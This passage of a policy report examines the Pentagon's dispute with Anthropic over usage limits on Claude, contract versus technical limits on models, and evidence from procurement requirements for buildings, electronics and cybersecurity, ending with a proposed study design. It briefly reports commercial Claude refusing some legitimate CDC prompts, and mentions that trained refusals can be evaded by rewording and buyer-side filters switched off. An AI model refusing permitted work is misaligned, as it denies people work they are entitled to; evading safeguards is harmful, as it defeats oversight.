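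On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that having Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law helps the government here because it concerns sabotage by "any person", while the law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

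Technology companies worry about the ruling's scope. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In its petition, filed on October 13, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive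 in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was known in early December 2026.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including systems its contractors supply. Lin's judgment protects the rest of Anthropic's business unless a higher court overturns it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October. A defense contractor may also use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The law firm Jones Walker points out that an agency may still prefer another vendor for a particular contract.

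### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

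If ten vendors each banned different uses, an officer would also have to know which list applied to which tool. Terms like "mass surveillance" have no obvious boundary. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If he understood them correctly, that requirement would be unworkable during a missile attack.

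Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may choose what it sells and a dissatisfied buyer may go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. He also drew on Anthropic's knowledge of its product, writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer can warn the army not to fly its helicopter in icy conditions without trying to direct military operations. But unreliability justifies a limit only until tests show that the system has become reliable.

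Technical knowledge is a weaker justification for the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main concern was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That danger comes largely from Claude working as intended. A company may refuse business because of this political judgment, but its engineers have no special authority on the question.

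Both sides could have had what they claimed to want if the Pentagon had bought from another company, and everyone in the California case agreed that it was free to do so. The government replied that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. That is a real problem, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The subcontractor problem also can't justify forbidding the caterer's subscription, and the government conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's order.

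### Limits in the contract, the law and the model

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a limit that existed only in writing. A military analyst might, for example, want Claude to combine purchased phone location records with the social media posts of 100,000 Americans, and government lawyers might consider this legal.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, the analyst would probably be breaking the contract, but Claude might still do the work, and Anthropic would not find out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the policy to be "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The buyer can remove a limit like this by persuading the vendor to drop it or by changing vendors, or it can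 break the limit in secret. To detect a secret breach, the vendor would need a right to audit the buyer, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to grant.

If the contract instead allows all lawful uses, the analyst can go ahead. The only limit is existing law, which the government can change without asking the vendor. Congress can amend a statute, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. Some clauses that look like bans also depend on rules the government can change. A hypothetical clause might read, "The system shall not direct a weapon where Department policy requires human control." If the Pentagon dropped that requirement from its policy, the clause would no longer prohibit anything.

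A limit built into the model or its deployment could stop the analyst directly. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. A buyer depends most on the vendor when the vendor runs a filter on its own servers. If the filter runs on the buyer's computers, the buyer's engineers may be able to switch it off. A refusal trained into the model is harder to remove, though users can sometimes get around it by rewording the request.

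Technical limits have a drawback for the vendor too. Anthropic could rebut the charge that it might sabotage an operation largely because it had so little control over Claude Gov. A vendor able to block forbidden uses remotely would have found that much harder. The best compromise is probably to train refusals into a fixed model, which the buyer can test before installation and the vendor cannot change during an operation. But the Pentagon would have had to accept such a model, and its January policy suggested that it would not.

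### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It claimed to have the same restrictions as Anthropic while accepting the "all lawful uses" standard that Anthropic had rejected, according to Briefly's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, a summary of an article on vendors' rights. OpenAI's restrictions are compatible with that standard if they repeat existing law or depend on how OpenAI deploys its models, but then they protect against different things than Anthropic's policy did.

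In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". His criticism is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because he was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. But it raises the question of whether the layer can block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, which an outsider would need to know.

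After public criticism, OpenAI revised its terms to add language about "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". That would include the analyst's purchased location records, so the addition could matter a great deal. How much it restricts depends on the rest of the contract, especially on whether the wording forbids a use outright or only when another law does.

Much less is known about other vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose from many vendors that had "never raised" such concerns. He said this while seeking a concession, and it doesn't establish what those vendors signed.

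### What the threat achieved

The prospect of military business had changed Anthropic's terms and product well before the ultimatum. The company wrote a looser usage policy for national security customers, supplied them with separate models, and gave up most of its remaining limits during the talks. This fits the earlier prediction that developers of general-purpose models would make a separate version for government. Nothing suggests that the Claude sold to private customers changed as a result.

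The ultimatum threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the value of the agreement, which was at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much, but it still kept the two limits. Michael's "very close" email suggests that Anthropic may have been willing to adjust the wording further, but the two sides never signed. No vendor is known to have changed a model because of the Pentagon's demand. Even if Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have used the same Claude Gov under a different contract.

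The revenue figure is Anthropic's own forecast, made in a lawsuit, and the March injunction prevented most of the loss. Before the injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's reputation had not suffered, citing reports of its revenue growth that spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was already in force.

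The dispute also harmed the government, though nobody has published a total cost. Agencies had to remove a tool that their own officials praised, and trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and had to re-engineer products. The government also needed Anthropic more than its February announcements implied. By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on the company's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

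The threat may have worked better on companies that never had a public dispute. A vendor that saw what happened to Anthropic could quietly drop a usage limit from its next draft contract without any court reviewing the change. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

Very little of this applies to an ordinary purchase. Eastbrook cannot declare its chatbot vendor a threat to national security or force it to supply a product. Anthropic also regarded the two limits as essential to its founding purpose, whereas an audit clause mostly costs a vendor money. Anthropic's refusal is therefore poor evidence of how vendors respond to ordinary contract terms.

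### Policy made by contract

Jessica Tillipman considers regulation by contract inadequate and sees the dispute as an example of the problem. In George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026), she argues that negotiations between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws and regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. She also argues that contracts may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons.

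Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected Americans only while the Pentagon used Claude, and only if the Pentagon kept its word. Those Americans were not parties to the contract and could not enforce the ban. When the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, different terms applied, and those terms changed after a public outcry.

Vendors may still deserve some say. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the government buys AI in several ways, each of which divides rights and bargaining power differently. The most common is to buy it as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. Briefly adds that contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. It is therefore fairly normal for a vendor to bring a usage policy to a negotiation, though not to ask for a limit on warfare. Tillipman told Axios that the biggest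 question was "What kind of business partner does the government want to be?"

Others have more faith in procurement. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a purchase can influence a weapon's design before a legal review determines whether the military may use it. A contract could, for instance, require a drone to record the reason for every target it proposes. This is a good argument for buyers that want such limits, but it helps little when the buyer is trying to remove them.

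Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that the threatened measures are coercion rather than bargaining and that Congress should settle the underlying questions. A statute on domestic surveillance would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, and officials could not negotiate it away when a contract came up for renewal. But Congress might well permit something that Anthropic prohibits. The company would then have the same choice as in February, between selling Claude for that use and losing the customer.

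## Measured effects of purchasing requirements on other products

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares AI systems sold under a contract clause with similar ones sold without it. Recent research on AI purchasing, including the FactSheet study by Kuehnert and colleagues, describes what vendors and buyers do. There is better evidence about what happened after governments set purchasing requirements for buildings, electronics and suppliers' cybersecurity.

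### Green buildings in California

Forty Californian cities had adopted green building policies by 2008, and most of these policies applied only to the city's own buildings. The policies usually required certification under LEED, a rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. A developer registers a project, earns points for features such as water efficiency or bike racks, and gets a certificate if the total is high enough.

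*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers, who did not have to follow these policies, also built more green buildings. The cities with policies were already larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The study instead matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or several signs of environmental concern. The study also matched 80 cities that had no policy themselves, but bordered a city that did, with 291 others.

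| Extra per year, compared with matched cities | Cities with a policy | Neighboring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Local professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |

The policies added about 0.56 government buildings a year in each city, so the private response was almost four times the direct effect.

The neighboring cities had not adopted a policy themselves, so favorable treatment by a green-minded permit office is unlikely to explain their results. But the evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare trends before and after adoption. The change in private building was still positive in the cities with policies, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The change was clearer in the neighboring cities, although professionals there were already getting accredited faster than in the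 matched cities before the policies began.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Architects and contractors had little reason to learn LEED until somebody wanted green buildings, and developers were reluctant to start until enough architects knew how to design them. A city that promised to build green gave the professionals their first customers. The effect was no larger in greener cities, although it should have been if the policies had worked by raising awareness.

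The cities also had several advantages. LEED was a ready-made standard with an outside certifier, certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent, and governments accounted for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their results to markets where the government's share is small or the requirement brings few direct benefits.

The building study is the best evidence that a purchasing requirement can reach other customers, and Coglianese and Lampmann relied on it when they argued that AI terms would spread. The study showed that a certificate spread, but it did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

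### One watt on standby

Many electronic devices draw power even when nobody is using them. In July 2001 President Bush ordered federal agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt on standby. If none was available, they had to buy the product with the lowest standby power, as long as it was practicable and cost-effective, according to the IEA's *Requirements for Energy Efficiency and Standby Power*.

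Few buyers would have asked for low standby power on their own, because it saves little money per device. A printer that draws four watts on standby instead of one for 6,000 hours a year uses an extra 18 kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.62 at 9 cents each. Manufacturers also rarely published standby power figures. *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* (Payne, Cheung and Fisher, 2014) describes how the Energy Department's federal efficiency program asked manufacturers for these figures, put them in a public database and set limits that enough products could meet. The limit was one watt for printers, three for desktop computers and four for fax machines. By 2014 the desktop limit had fallen to one watt.

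Payne and colleagues, whose laboratory supported the program, conclude that manufacturers adjusted their products to meet the limits. This is plausible, since putting one power supply in every printer would normally be easier than making a special federal model. But they have no comparison group, and researchers had been proposing a one-watt standard since 1998, so some manufacturers might have cut standby power anyway.

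The program's data can't now show how far the change spread. The program came to rely on data from Energy Star, the government's efficiency label, partly because an audit had raised doubts about figures supplied by manufacturers. Energy Star's independent tests made the data more trustworthy, but they covered only products that qualified for the label. The program therefore no longer had data on the rest of the market, where any wider effect would have appeared.

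Federal buyers also didn't automatically obey the order. The program had no budget to audit them, so it worked with GSA to mark qualifying products in the government's online store and warn buyers who were about to choose one that didn't qualify. The requirement applied even to small purchases made with a government card, according to *Federal Requirements and Acquisition Guidance for Low Standby Power Products*. AI contract terms usually don't cover these purchases.

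### What defense suppliers declared and what assessors found

Since 2016, Pentagon contracts have required suppliers that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on suppliers to judge their own compliance. In 2019, its inspector general found that suppliers did not consistently meet the requirements.

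In the most striking case, LOGZONE, a logistics company with two Navy contracts, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. Government assessors examined its systems in February 2024 and scored them at −170, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). The company had received about $682,000 under the contracts and agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* notes that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

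LOGZONE is an extreme case, but the problem was common. Three-quarters of the 220 suppliers that Pentagon experts had assessed over about three years had failed to implement baseline controls their contracts required and had to sign agreements to fix the weaknesses, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, which cites the head of the Pentagon's assessment center. The 220 may not be typical, and a supplier can fall short by missing only some of the 110 requirements, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of all suppliers had terrible security. There is also no comparison group, so the suppliers might have done even less without the clause.

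The buyer had more power in this example than in the other two. The Pentagon had a detailed standard, large contracts and the threat of fraud claims, but it lacked routine independent testing. An official quoted by PubKGroup pointed out that self-reporting also hurts honest bidders, because they pay for security while competing with companies that only claim to have it.

The Pentagon responded by requiring many suppliers to pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract. It estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. About three-quarters of its suppliers are small businesses. GAO warned that there might not be enough assessors. Reuters reported that the Pentagon had not properly checked that the companies it authorized as assessors were eligible (*DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance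 risks*, 2026).

The Department of War suspended the outside assessments on July 13, 2026, four months before they were due to become a general requirement. Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements, but most will again assess themselves, and the government will check some of those assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a request for comments supported the pause. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

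In a survey of 302 suppliers, the average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share of suppliers that were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 89 to 65 percent (MeriTalk, 2026). Without outside checks, it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

### The case for the comparison

Buyers today know roughly as little about chatbots' accuracy as federal buyers knew about standby power in 2001. If many cities asked vendors for error rates on the same task and published the results, they could set a limit that several products already met, then tighten it as the products improved. For a narrow task, such as answering questions about trash collection, a city can write a test and count the errors.

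Green building suggests another way clauses could work, even if no vendor changes its model for everyone. If enough cities required independent tests, more firms would learn to test chatbots, and a hospital or bank could hire the same firms. AI testing standards are still developing, as green building standards were when the Californian cities acted. A large group of buyers could give testers a reason to invest in one method.

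Some AI requirements would also benefit private customers directly, as LEED certification benefits landlords. Nearly everyone wants a more accurate chatbot, so a vendor that corrects wrong answers for a city has a good reason to include the fix in its standard product.

### The case against it

The first difficulty is that AI behavior is harder to measure than standby power. Two engineers with meters should get nearly the same power reading, but a chatbot's accuracy depends on who writes the questions and who marks the answers. Eastbrook's results would be of very little use to a tax office. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) adds that AI is harder to specify in a tender than ordinary software because it is opaque and its outputs are probabilistic. Vendors and buyers also have different information. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines vendor-run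 software that warns when students are struggling, argues that the vendor knows the training data and what the system optimizes, while the institution knows its students. The contract keeps each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions.

A printer's standby power also stays much the same after the sale, whereas a vendor can replace a chatbot's model. An AI clause would therefore need a new test after each important change, which costs more than testing a printer once. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the Pentagon's cybersecurity program to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time.

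Governments' bargaining power varies by product. They are the main customers for sentencing software but probably account for a much smaller share of general-purpose chatbot sales. Difficult terms can also drive vendors away. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found that AI companies often cited complex purchasing procedures as a factor in deciding not to work with the Pentagon.

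A vendor also does not have to sell the same AI product to every customer. It may find it cheaper to give governments their own version, as in the earlier bargaining example.

The case for contract clauses is stronger for testing and documentation than for the model's behavior. Of the three comparisons, defense cybersecurity is the closest to AI and the least encouraging. It also involves software that changes, suppliers that know more than the buyer, and requirements that only an expert can check. If AI clauses rely on vendors' own reports, many of those reports will probably be too optimistic.

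### A study that would test an AI clause

Suppose 40 cities with similar chatbots agree to adopt the same contract clause, which requires 90 percent correct answers, notice of any new model, and repairs when the system fails a test. All of their contracts come up for renewal within two years. A lottery divides the cities into four groups of ten, and a new group adds the clause every six months.

Independent testers start a year before the first group does. Every three months, they ask each chatbot 400 questions drawn from a large secret pool, including the chatbots in cities still waiting for the clause. The waiting cities are essential because chatbots tend to improve anyway. Suppose average accuracy in the first group rises from 82 to 91 percent in the six months after the clause takes effect, while accuracy in the waiting cities rises from 81 to 86. The estimated effect of the clause is

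(91 − 82) − (86 − 81) = 4 percentage points

Chance in the choice of questions would make this uncertain by about 1.8 points either way, and real differences between cities would add to that. The staggered start helps to rule out other causes, because a popular new model might raise everyone's scores in one particular month but is unlikely to raise each group's scores just after that group adopts the clause.

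The design has a serious weakness if the cities share vendors. A vendor that repairs its standard product for the first group also improves the chatbots in the waiting cities. The measured difference could then shrink to zero when the clause has had its widest effect. Forty cities that buy from four vendors also provide much less independent evidence than forty cities that each have their own vendor. The lottery should therefore assign vendors rather than cities, so that all of a vendor's cities start together, and the study should include as many vendors as possible.

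The testers should also put the questions to the versions that vendors sell privately, and to chatbots from companies outside the study, to find out whether improvements reach other customers. Simcoe and Toffel similarly gave the neighboring cities their own comparison group. The standby program can no longer make such a comparison because it stopped collecting data on the wider market.

Some cities will fail to get the clause signed. Others will acquire AI without it, through purchases below the cost threshold or features that vendors add later. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes both loopholes. The researchers should still count these cities in the groups the lottery assigned them to, because excluding them would mean comparing the most capable buyers with everyone else. They should also keep testing any chatbot whose vendor withdraws because of the clause, since the average could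 otherwise rise just because the worst vendor left.

Finally, the researchers could randomly split the vendors in each group into two halves. All would sign the same accuracy requirement, but one half would report their own results to the cities, while the other would have to pass the independent test. The testers would secretly measure every chatbot in both halves. Comparing the halves would show how much of any improvement came from the written requirement and how much from the prospect of an outside check. For the vendors that reported their own results, the researchers could also calculate the gap between the declared and measured error rates, as the Pentagon's assessors did for LOGZONE.
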